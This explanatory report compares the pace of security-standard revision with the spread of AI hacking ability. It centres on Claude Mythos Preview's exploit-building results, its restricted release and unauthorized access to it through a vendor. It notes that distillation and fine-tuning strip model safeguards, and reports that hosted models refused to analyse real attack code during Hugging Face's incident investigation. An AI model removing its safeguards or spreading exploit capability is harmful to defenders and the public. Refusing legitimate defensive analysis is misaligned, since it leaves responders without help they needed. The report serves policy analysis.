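# How quickly security standards change and how quickly AI hacking ability spreads

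## What is being compared

Most organisations base their computer defences on security rules, which are documents that set out how strong an encryption key must be, how fast to install a software fix, or what a shop may store about a payment card. Standards bodies, government agencies and regulators write these rules and revise them when attackers learn to do something new. A revision can take anything from a few days to a few decades. AI models have been acquiring attackers' skills, and a new level of skill tends to appear first in the products of a few leading companies, then some months later in models that anyone can download. This report compares the two speeds to see whether rule-makers can update the rules, and organisations can apply them, before a new hacking ability becomes widely available.

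### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's staff had spent a few weeks using the model to look for vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can exploit). They found thousands that the software's developers did not know about, called zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

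After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a working method of using it. The ability to produce exploits rose abruptly from Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, to Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave both models a set of already-fixed flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had completed any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

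Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the aim was to let defenders start securing the most important systems before models with similar abilities became broadly available.

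Nobody could tell defenders how long they had before AI hacking ability spread. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but gave no date. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than specific training, and other developers were pursuing the same improvements. Just Security, a law and policy publication, pointed out that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, and that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted a Chinese model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Tang was talking about his own industry's prospects, so his forecast should be treated with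 some caution.

### Who writes security rules, and whom they bind

Security documents differ in how binding they are. Guidance is official advice and is not binding by itself. A standard is an agreed technical document that is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires it. A binding directive is an order that named organisations must follow. One agency can issue more than one of these types, and the same document can be compulsory for some organisations and optional for others.

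| Rule-maker | What it issues | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Standards and guidelines, including those for encryption | US federal agencies, for its federal standards; others by choice or contract |
| ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | Joint standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing security | Nobody by default, though customers often demand a certificate |
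| IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force | Technical specifications for internet protocols | Nobody by law; software that ignores them may fail to connect |
| PCI Security Standards Council, founded by payment card companies | The data security standard for card payments | Businesses that handle card data, through their contracts |
| CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Directives, alerts and advice | Federal civilian agencies, for directives only |
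| NCSC, the UK National Cyber Security Centre | Guidance | Nobody, unless a regulator or contract adopts it |
| Sector regulators, for instance in banking or energy | Rules and supervisory expectations | The firms they supervise |
| The European Union | Laws, and requests for standards to support them | Organisations within each law's scope, including foreign firms that sell there |

CISA's directives are narrow on paper. *BOD 16-03* (2016) defines a binding operational directive as a compulsory direction to federal executive departments and agencies to safeguard federal information and systems. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020), the threat need only be "known or reasonably suspected", so CISA does not have to wait for an attack before issuing one. According to *CISA Emergency & Binding Operational Directives*, a compliance page from the government hosting service Cloud.gov,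 emergency directives require immediate action on critical vulnerabilities, while binding operational directives set continuing requirements.

CISA's orders can affect organisations they do not legally bind. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer the rest. A CISA official quoted by AFCEA, an association for military and government technology professionals, said that "our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch", and encouraged everyone else to treat the directive as best practice. The law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the order does not apply to federal contractors, but that agencies must review the contracts of those who run or support their systems. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026), the programme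 that approves cloud services for US government use, announced that it would make matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Cloud companies outside CISA's authority can therefore face a deadline that originated in a CISA order.

In the European Union, by contrast, a law states general duties and technical standards supply the detail. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, demands an "appropriate level of cybersecurity". If a manufacturer meets a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal), its product is legally presumed to comply. Without such a standard, the manufacturer must show that the product satisfies the Act's general wording. The law and the standards follow separate timetables, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that makers of AI agents (models that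 carry out multi-step tasks independently) face a period in which the Act's requirements are enforceable but the standards do not yet exist. The full product requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

### From a new threat to a working defence

The institutional side of the comparison starts with a threat shift, meaning a dated, public demonstration that attackers can do something that existing guidance did not assume. Anthropic's announcement is a candidate. The demonstration must be public because a standards committee with no access to the model could not have reacted to its earlier private use. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic's researchers had been testing the model for about a month, and some partners had used it for several weeks.

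Recognition comes next, when a responsible body acknowledges that its assumptions may no longer hold. This can happen quickly, but a statement of this kind does not change any rules. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a statement on keeping the defenders' advantage in the age of frontier AI on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national cyber defence, cites it.

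The people who then draft the new text make assumptions about attackers that will stay in the finished rule for years and can become outdated before it takes effect. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) calls the period when these assumptions are made the "assumption-formation window", and compares the legislative history of the Cyber Resilience Act with the hacking milestones of AI agents. The European Commission proposed the Act in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. In April 2024, when the Act was close to adoption, researchers showed that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 publicly known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions. *Certifying Ghosts* finds no provision in the enacted text for agents used in this way.

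Once a standard is drafted, a committee, ministry or legislature must approve it before it is published. Approval can be slow for reasons unrelated to the threat, because members have to agree. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes staged release of AI models, presents formal global standards such as ISO certifications as the ideal, but calls the processes behind them "sluggish" compared with the technology.

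Rule-makers usually allow a transition period after publishing a standard, so that organisations can budget, buy equipment and test the change. The compliance date that follows is a legal deadline, and the standard affects an attacker only once the protection is running on the systems that need it. This last stage is a working defence. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the time between the release of a software fix and its installation on a given device. During this gap, the fix can increase the risk to anyone who has not installed it, because an attacker can study it to locate the flaw.

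Institutional lag means the time from a change in the threat to revised guidance. Any figure for it needs a label showing whether that time ends when the guidance is published or when compliance is required.

### From a closed model to an attacker

On the AI side, the comparison starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. Developers usually keep such models closed, meaning that users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back but never hold a copy of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their weights, training code and data. Few public models come with all three, so "open-weight" is more accurate than "open source"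 for most of them.

For misuse, open and closed models differ in what the developer can still do after release. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. A developer that releases a model's weights can do none of these, because users run the model on their own machines and keep their copies. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by further training. People find ways around a hosted model's safeguards too, but the company can repair them the next day.

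Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", adds to the problem by copying abilities from one model to another. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that the method transfers the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and that open release then makes the resulting model available to malicious users of every kind. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers with a commercial interest in stopping others from distilling their models, but the technical point still holds.

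Open-weight models also have benefits. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities, and opposed banning them. Defenders also use them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026. The company's investigators first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse the real attack code. They then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own systems.

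The second stage on this side is the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably to a leading closed model on cyber tests. Diffusion lag is the time between the two models' releases. The measured lag depends on the test, and the estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* range from about three to seven months. A match on one task also does not imply a match on another. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided.

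The third stage is use by attackers, which can come before the second. A well-funded group can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or distil its own model, and the intruders who reached Mythos Preview through a vendor did not have to download it. Attackers may also start using a model long after the second stage. The Chinese developer Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but recommended at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. A small criminal group could download the weights but do little with them unless someone with the hardware rented out a copy.

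### Why a lag needs two named ends

Much of the disagreement about whether rules "keep up" with AI arises because people are timing different things. Even in the Mythos case, the starting point can be disputed. Meserole argued that the model's abilities followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. Google's Big Sleep agent, for example, had already found about 20 zero-days by the summer of 2025. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend.

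The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Meserole's evidence concerns general programming tests and the discovery of flaws, while Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploit building, an area in which the Firefox results also show a jump. The right starting date therefore depends on the assumption behind each rule. If a rule rests on the assumption that only skilled people find new flaws, the threat had shifted by 2025 at the latest. April 2026 is a better date for a rule based on the assumption that exploits take scarce expert labour.

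The choice of end point can change the result just as much. The time from 7 April 2026 to CISA's Directive 26-04, whatever prompted it, is 64 days, while the time to the date by which FedRAMP requires its matching rules is 244 days. Both figures are correct, but either would be misleading if quoted without its end point.

Commey gives an exact condition for the defenders' head start. Let D be the time at which the selected defenders have their protection deployed, A the time at which capable attackers first obtain an adequate substitute by any route, and R the time of the model's public release. Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if D comes before both A and R. Anthropic planned no general release of Mythos Preview, so the deadline was A. Attackers could obtain a substitute in several ways, including through a comparable open-weight model from another company. D is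 also demanding, because it requires fixes to be in place. Carlini and colleagues reported that, on the day of the April announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found by then. By early June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

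## How a standard or regulation is revised, and where the time goes

Rule-makers draft and approve their texts under written procedures, many of which set time limits. Comparing those limits with the durations auditors have recorded shows roughly how much of a revision's time is spent on voting and public comment, and how much on drafting, checks and waiting for attention. Each duration below starts when a body opens a project. Institutional lag is longer because it also includes the time between the threat shift and the decision to open the project.

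### NIST guidance

NIST issues much of its security guidance as Special Publications (SPs). It reviews the cryptographic ones periodically, and starts by asking for comments on the existing text. NIST took comments on two parts of SP 800-57, its guide to managing cryptographic keys, until 30 September 2025. In a similar call that closed on 31 January 2025, it asked how to modify SP 800-56C, which covers part of how two parties agree on a secret key, for use with methods that resist quantum computers. If NIST decides to revise a publication, its staff write a draft and publish it for comment. They then issue either the final version or a second draft.

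The manual for this process went through the same steps, although it is an interagency report, not a Special Publication. The final version, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid, 2016), reflects comments on two drafts. NIST opened the first comment period in February 2014 and finished the document about 25 months later, in March 2016. It accepted comments on the second draft (NIST, 2015) for nine weeks, from 23 January to 27 March, then took almost another year to finish the document. An outside panel was also reviewing NIST's methods at the time, so an ordinary revision may go faster.

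Organisations can start preparing before the final version appears. NIST suggests that federal agencies closely follow the development of new publications to help with planning and transition.

### ISO/IEC standards

National standards bodies send experts to write the text of an international standard and then vote on it. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages in the current edition of their Directives, which took effect on 5 October 2026.

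| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on starting a new standard, and at least four or five must promise experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair decides so |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft, and on further drafts if they disagree | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
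| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | They vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

A draft passes the enquiry or the final vote if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Before the enquiry, the committee's chair must judge that there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Consensus does not require unanimity, but the committee must respond to every comment.

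A revision can skip the proposal vote. With one committee draft, the comment and voting periods take at least 26 weeks, which is within the three to seven months that Epoch AI estimates open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The Directives allow up to 54 more weeks for the work around those periods: 4 to compile comments, 16 to submit the agreed draft, 16 to prepare the final text after the enquiry, 12 to circulate it and 6 to publish. Some of this work is substantive, but the time allowed for editing and administration is about twice the minimum for commenting and voting. The fastest route skips the committee draft and the final vote. If the enquiry leads to no technical changes, the standard can be published about four months after the enquiry vote opens.

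The committee may submit the final draft 24 weeks before publication, and it cannot make technical changes after that. If attackers demonstrated a new technique during those weeks, members could vote to reject the draft, or publish it and start an amendment. They could not use the quick correction procedure, because ISO and IEC allow it only for mistakes in the text, not for information that has become outdated.

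ISO committees used to choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months when they opened a project. ISO (2026) removed the tracks, and its central office now cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. A project that used the full extension and all the time allowed after that would take about four and a half years. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a self-described "somewhat cynical" commentary on ISO27001security by a long-time member of the joint committee on information security, says the deadline may lead to less polished standards. Its author also expects that a national body could now defeat a project it opposes by stalling until time runs out.

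From May 2027, ISO will replace its five-yearly systematic review of standards with "stability dates". A committee must confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition within five years, but each confirmation can then last up to 12 years. Committees may still start a revision earlier if they see a need, so the change mainly affects standards that nobody is monitoring.

### US regulations

A US agency that wants to bind private companies usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comment and then publish a final rule. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is "major", a category for rules with large economic effects. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before each of the two publications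 and generally has 90 days each time. Independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are exempt from this review.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 rules from four agencies, which took just over four years on average. An SEC rule on electronic shareholder forums took eight months, while a Food and Drug Administration rule on drug labelling took almost 14 years. None of the 16 concerned cybersecurity, and GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or rules.

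The 16 timelines in the GAO data add up to about 68 years, and 42 of those years, or 62%, passed before the agencies had published a proposal. Public comment cannot explain that part of the delay, because it had not yet begun. Officials also told GAO that staff sometimes spent years on an issue before a rulemaking officially started, and the figures leave out that work.

Other estimates differ because they start from a different point or cover different rules. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took an average of about 2.5 years from their first appearance in the government's regulatory agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average was more than four years if the agency had issued an advance notice, an optional early request for views. Legal Planet points out that the notice may not have caused the delay, because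 agencies may use it mainly for complicated or contentious rules. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) put the average at more than seven years for safety and health standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) developed between 1981 and 2010.

### EU harmonised standards

After the European Commission requests a harmonised standard, European standards organisations draft the text and consultants check it for the Commission. Following the finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

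The whole sequence took an average of 6.1 years in 2024. *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a position paper by CEN and CENELEC, two of the three organisations that draft these standards, breaks this down into three phases. The request took 1.7 years. Drafting took 3.1 years for a text written in Europe and 4.4 years for one that started from ISO/IEC work. Final submission and citation took 1.2 years. Faster drafting would not shorten the other two phases, which together took almost three years.

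Given these averages, the gap in the Cyber Resilience Act looks predictable. If the Commission had begun preparing a request in April 2024, shortly before the Act was adopted, a standard developed at the average pace would be ready in mid-2030, more than two years after the full product requirements take effect.

The standards bodies and the Commission disagree about the cause of the delay. CEN and CENELEC blame the additional checks, and note that European standards without a harmonised status take only 2.6 to 2.7 years to draft. Harmonised standards take about half a year longer if they are European texts and 1.8 years longer if they are based on ISO/IEC texts. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) gives several reasons, including recurrent quality problems in the drafts, poor coordination and slow adoption of digital tools.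 Both sides have an interest in the answer. The comparison of drafting times is also imperfect, because a text that has to satisfy a law may be harder to write even without the additional checks.

The Commission now takes longer to adopt a request. Slides in the Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) give the time as 0.8 to 1 year before the EU reformed the system in 2012 and 1.7 years in the 2024 evaluation. But CEN and CENELEC report that the Commission's share of the citation phase fell from 0.9 years to 0.7 in 2026.

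### Which delays are worth having

Public comment can catch mistakes. According to an earlier finding cited in GAO's 2026 report, agencies that issued urgent rules before asking for comments frequently amended them in response. But consultation does not catch everything. NIST first published SP 800-90 in 2006 and reopened it for public review in September 2013, after people raised concerns about the security of an algorithm in it. By then, organisations had relied on the document for seven years. A longer comment period helps only if somebody uses it to find the flaw and the rule-maker acts on it.

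Consensus among national bodies helps a standard gain acceptance. World Trade Organization rules give special status to international standards developed according to certain principles, including openness and consensus. A standard written faster by a smaller group might be technically better but reach fewer products. In the EU, the Commission added further checks in response to the Court of Justice treating harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Commission considers these checks necessary, although it concedes that they made the process less efficient.

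The value of economic analysis and White House review is harder to judge. US agencies must assess costs and benefits for rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. Officials told GAO in 2009 that the newer analytical requirements added little to their work, while two older laws, on paperwork and on small businesses, took more resources. White House review led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules that went through it, including changes to the regulatory text of five. GAO did not assess whether the changes improved the rules. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, puts a typical review at about two and a half months. Two such reviews would take up only about five months of GAO's four-year average, though a witness at a Senate hearing on OSHA said that reviews of its rules could take years.

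Much of the remaining time is spent waiting. OSHA took 19 years to issue a standard for construction scaffolds. Revae Moran, the GAO director responsible for the OSHA study, said in Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) that the agency sometimes started a set of rules, then put it aside for years to work on other issues. *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, by the employment law firm Littler, reports her testimony that Congress had set deadlines for 9 of the 58 standards in the study, and that OSHA finished those nine in half the time on average. A difference that large suggests that the delays came more from OSHA's limited attention than from the analysis the standards required, although Congress may have picked problems that were easier or already well understood.

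Finished documents can also wait to be cited or published. According to the European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*, the Commission's database listed 596 harmonised standards around 2017 that the drafting organisations had submitted but the Commission had not cited. In the United States, health officials told GAO that long and complex rules can take weeks to process for publication.

Staff shortages may explain some of the queues, but there is little evidence. None of the agencies in GAO's 2009 study routinely tracked the staff time spent on each rule. A transportation official told GAO that such data could show how many more staff days it would take to speed up the process. In Europe, the Commission points to ageing technical experts, and to small firms and civil society groups that cannot spare people for long committee work.

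A revision can also create more work on the documents and certificates that depend on the revised text. ANAB (2026), an American body that accredits certifiers and inspectors, announced new editions of two accreditation standards that ISO and IEC had last revised in 2012. It had not yet issued all its transition guidance, so the organisations it accredits had the new texts before they had the full details of how to move to them. Dependence on other documents may also help explain why harmonised standards based on ISO/IEC work take longer, since a change that the Commission's consultants want may need the agreement of an international committee with no duty to follow EU law. ISO and IEC limit the problem within their own system by asking committees to prioritise standards that other standards depend on.

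The table below shows how long each procedure takes. The European figure is an average and NIST's comes from a single document, so those rows have gaps. The typical ISO/IEC figure is the drafting time for non-harmonised European standards that started from ISO/IEC texts.

| Procedure and period counted | Shortest | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance, from first comment period to final text | – | About 2 years | – |
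| ISO/IEC revision, from the decision to revise to publication | About 4 months, plus drafting | About 2.7 years | About 4.5 years |
| US regulation, from start of work to final rule | 8 months | About 4 years; over 7 for workplace safety | Almost 14 years; 19 for workplace safety |
| EU harmonised standard, from preparing the request to citation | – | 6.1 years | – |

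## How long past revisions took after a threat changed

Official records of a revision usually leave out the time before the project opened, so measuring institutional lag requires individual cases with known dates. Seven revisions published since 2015 have dates good enough to measure the lag, and two other US rules are still unfinished. The lags below are in calendar months, so October 2014 to April 2015 counts as six.

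Delays can occur before or after a rule changes. Most of the time it took to end forced password changes passed before any official body accepted the evidence against them. The rule-maker for early TLS, an outdated form of web encryption, published a ban within months but then gave businesses two extra years to comply.

### Forced password changes

Many organisations used to make people choose a new password every month or quarter, a practice that goes back at least to a 1985 US Defense Department guideline. At that time an attacker might need months to crack a password, so a regular change could replace it before the attacker succeeded. A change was also supposed to lock out an intruder who had already learned the password, which works only if the intruder cannot guess the new password from the old one.

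Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested that assumption on the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university. Their program tried common small edits to an old password, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", starting with those most likely to work. Using 534 edits, applied up to three in a row, it found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. This result assumes unlimited guesses, for instance against a stolen password file. Against a live login page, which allows only a few attempts, the attack succeeded in 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

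Strong passwords did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into five groups by password strength, the program broke about 54% of the weakest group and 40% of the strongest. They suspected that people who had worked hard on one good password were unwilling to put in that effort again.

The study covered accounts from only one university and had no comparison group of users who never had to change their passwords. A forced change also still stopped the attacker in more than half of the accounts. A cautious committee could reasonably have asked for more evidence in 2010, but waiting until the middle of the decade is harder to defend.

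CESG, the British body whose work the NCSC later took over, was the first government agency to change its advice. It advised against regular expiry in September 2015, 59 months after the study. NIST put similar advice into a public draft in mid-2016 and published the final version of SP 800-63B, its guideline on passwords and other login methods, in June 2017. That was 80 months after the study, and public drafting took only about a year of that time. Probably nobody felt much urgency, because the study showed a weakness in an existing defence, not a new wave of break-ins.

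The 2017 text only recommended that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes unless they had evidence that someone had compromised the password. Revision 4 replaced this with "shall not", which is binding on anyone who has to follow the guideline. The document history in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) lists a first draft in December 2022, a second in August 2024 and the final text on 31 July 2025. NIST describes an almost four-year process with nearly 6,000 individual comments. Little of that work concerned password expiry, since the revision covered the whole set of digital identity guidelines, including how to check that people are who they claim to be.

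The White House budget office expects federal agencies to apply new NIST guidelines to their existing systems within a year, so the ban on forced password changes took effect for those systems in July 2026, 189 months after the study. Agencies could have stopped requiring the changes at any time after June 2017.

Other organisations were slow to notice. When the second draft of Revision 4 came out in 2024, many people thought the advice was new. A post on the website of the digital identity specialist Nat Sakimura, *NIST SP800-63B-4 2pd password standards have been followed since 2017*, pointed out that the advice was seven years old. Microsoft had dropped password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. But the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the rules for card payments, kept a 90-day password change in its 2022 standard as one of two options for accounts protected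 by a password alone, even though NIST advised against such changes.

### Early TLS in card payments

TLS is the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. It replaced SSL, whose last version, SSL 3.0, dates from 1996. "Early TLS" mainly means TLS 1.0, released in 1999. By 2014 a much better version, TLS 1.2, had been available for six years.

Google's *This POODLE bites*, published on 14 October 2014, described an attack on SSL 3.0. Browsers at the time retried failed connections with older versions of the protocol because some faulty servers could not handle the newer ones. An attacker on the same network could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, and could then work out parts of the encrypted data. *POODLE* (Jones, 2015) cites an SSL Pulse survey that found 98% of web servers supported SSL 3.0 that month, so almost every website was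 exposed.

Three days later, the US government's computer emergency team issued an alert, *SSL 3.0 Protocol Vulnerability and POODLE Attack* (US-CERT, 2014). The PCI Council took four months to respond. On 13 February 2015 it announced that SSL no longer met its definition of strong cryptography, and on 15 April it published a revised standard, PCI DSS 3.1 (Tenable, *PCI SSC Announces the End of SSL Usage*). The new version banned SSL and early TLS from new systems and required businesses to remove them from most existing ones by 30 June 2016, according to the law firm Jones Day (2015).

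Six months from a change in the threat to publication is very fast for a standard. The Council could move quickly partly because newer versions of TLS already existed, so it did not have to develop a replacement. It also did not have to make the technical case from scratch, because in April 2014, before POODLE was disclosed, NIST had advised against SSL and TLS 1.0 on servers for government-only applications.

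In December 2015 the Council moved the deadline back by two years, to 30 June 2018. Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said the migration had proved technically simple but had raised many business problems (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). The Council wanted to protect merchants from data theft, he said, but "not at the expense of turning away business". Some payment companies served thousands of customers around the world with different SSL and TLS set-ups, and switching off the old versions would have cut off any customer who could not use the new ones. Merchants were also dealing with the introduction of chip cards in the United States and the replacement of SHA-1, an ageing cryptographic algorithm.

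In *Date Change for Migrating from SSL and Early TLS*, Gray (2015) thanks several organisations for feedback, including NIST, trade associations for restaurants and retailers, and a group that shares threat information among financial firms. The trade associations' members would have had to pay for the migration, so the associations' feedback is better evidence of its cost than of the risk to cardholders.

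The Council kept some earlier requirements in place. Payment processors and other service providers had to offer a newer version of TLS by June 2016, and a business that had not finished migrating needed a written plan for reducing the risk in the meantime. Payment terminals could keep using the old protocols after 2018 if someone had verified that the known attacks did not work on those terminals.

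The extension also let businesses comply with the standard while using encryption that the Council considered broken. Card rules require regular scans for vulnerabilities, and a business normally has to correct any flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a ten-point severity scale. Some SSL flaws scored 4.3 and had no fix. Gray explained that until June 2018, a business could show its migration plan to the scanning company, which would record the flaw as an exception.

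The PCI Council published its revision 6 months after POODLE and required compliance 44 months after it, instead of the 20 months first planned. Mozilla switched off SSL 3.0 in Firefox about seven weeks after the attack became public. A browser maker can do this in one software update, but the PCI Council had to wait for merchants, processors and banks, many of whom could not upgrade until their customers did.

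### Text messages, payment pages and the power grid

Many websites send a login code by text message as a second check after the password. In December 2014, researchers at a hacker conference in Hamburg showed that they could intercept text messages through weaknesses in SS7, the system that routes calls and messages between phone networks. NIST proposed phasing out text-message codes in its mid-2016 draft, but the final text of June 2017, 30 months after the demonstration, let agencies keep them if they warned users about the risk, offered an alternative and planned for a replacement. Revision 4 kept text messages in this restricted category. NIST had reason to compromise, because a code that a skilled attacker can intercept still protects most people better than a password alone.

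In September 2018 British Airways disclosed that attackers had stolen customers' card details from its website. They had added code that copied the details as people typed them in, so protecting stored data could not have prevented the theft. The PCI Council warned merchants about this kind of theft in August 2019. PCI DSS 4.0, a general rewrite of the standard published in March 2022, added requirements for merchants to keep track of every script on their payment pages and to detect unauthorised changes. Both were optional until 31 March 2025. Two months before that date, the Council reduced the burden, as it had shortly before the early TLS deadline, by removing both requirements from the short self-assessment form that many small online shops use. Those shops had only to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to script attacks.

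The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order, approve or reject reliability standards for the US power grid, but an industry body called NERC writes them. In June 2014, security researchers reported that attackers had hidden malware, later known as Havex, in software downloads on the websites of industrial equipment suppliers. A power company could have installed it without breaking any existing rule. FERC proposed a supply-chain standard in July 2015 and ordered one in July 2016. NERC took 14 months to write and file it, and FERC took another 13 to approve it, in October 2018. Power companies had to comply from 1 October 2020, three months later than planned because of the pandemic.

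That makes 52 months from Havex to an approved standard and 76 months to compliance. Counted from FERC's 2016 order, the figures are 27 and 51 months. The shorter figures fairly measure how NERC and FERC performed after the order, but they leave out the two years before it, when attackers already had the method and no rule required utilities to defend against it.

### Revisions that no single threat caused

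Some of the most widely used security standards are general catalogues that are revised for many reasons at once. NIST's SP 800-53, for example, lists security controls for US federal systems. NIST published Revision 4 in April 2013 and Revision 5 in September 2020, three years after the first public draft of Revision 5. Revision 5 added a group of controls on supply-chain risk, but it also brought in privacy controls and reorganised much of the text. Agencies had until September 2021 to adopt it.

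ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, was revised in October 2013 and not again until October 2022. Certified organisations then had until the end of October 2025 to move to the new edition. It reduced the list of controls from 114 to 93, of which 11 were new, including controls on cloud services and on gathering information about threats.

The SP 800-53 editions were 89 months apart, and those of ISO/IEC 27001 were 108 months apart. These intervals give an idea of how long after a new threat the next edition might appear, but they are not institutional lags, because neither starts with a threat shift. If threats arise evenly over time, the average one appears halfway between editions, about 45 months before the next SP 800-53 or 54 months before the next ISO/IEC 27001. These delays matter less than they would for a rule about a specific technology,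 because both documents tell organisations to assess their own risks. A well-run organisation should therefore respond to a new attack without waiting for a new edition.

### Two unfinished US rules

In December 2020, two months after the power-grid standard took effect, investigators found that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US east coast. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links both attacks to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Before the Act, the government relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. The Act requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours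 and ransom payments within 24, but these requirements take effect only once CISA has issued a detailed rule.

CISA published a proposed rule on 4 April 2024, and in September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda listed May 2026 for the final rule, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. SC Media later reported a target of September 2026 and blamed part of the delay on a shutdown of CISA's parent department. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). By then CISA had missed the Act's deadline by more than a year. Many comments on the proposal had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules.

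The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that White House reviews of this kind have often taken only a few weeks, so publication may be close. But in November 2026, 71 months after the SolarWinds discovery, the rule was still unpublished. The rule is meant to let CISA see attacks early enough to warn other potential victims, though it would not have blocked any attack by itself. For now, reporting under the Act remains voluntary, according to CISA's *CIRCIA FAQs*.

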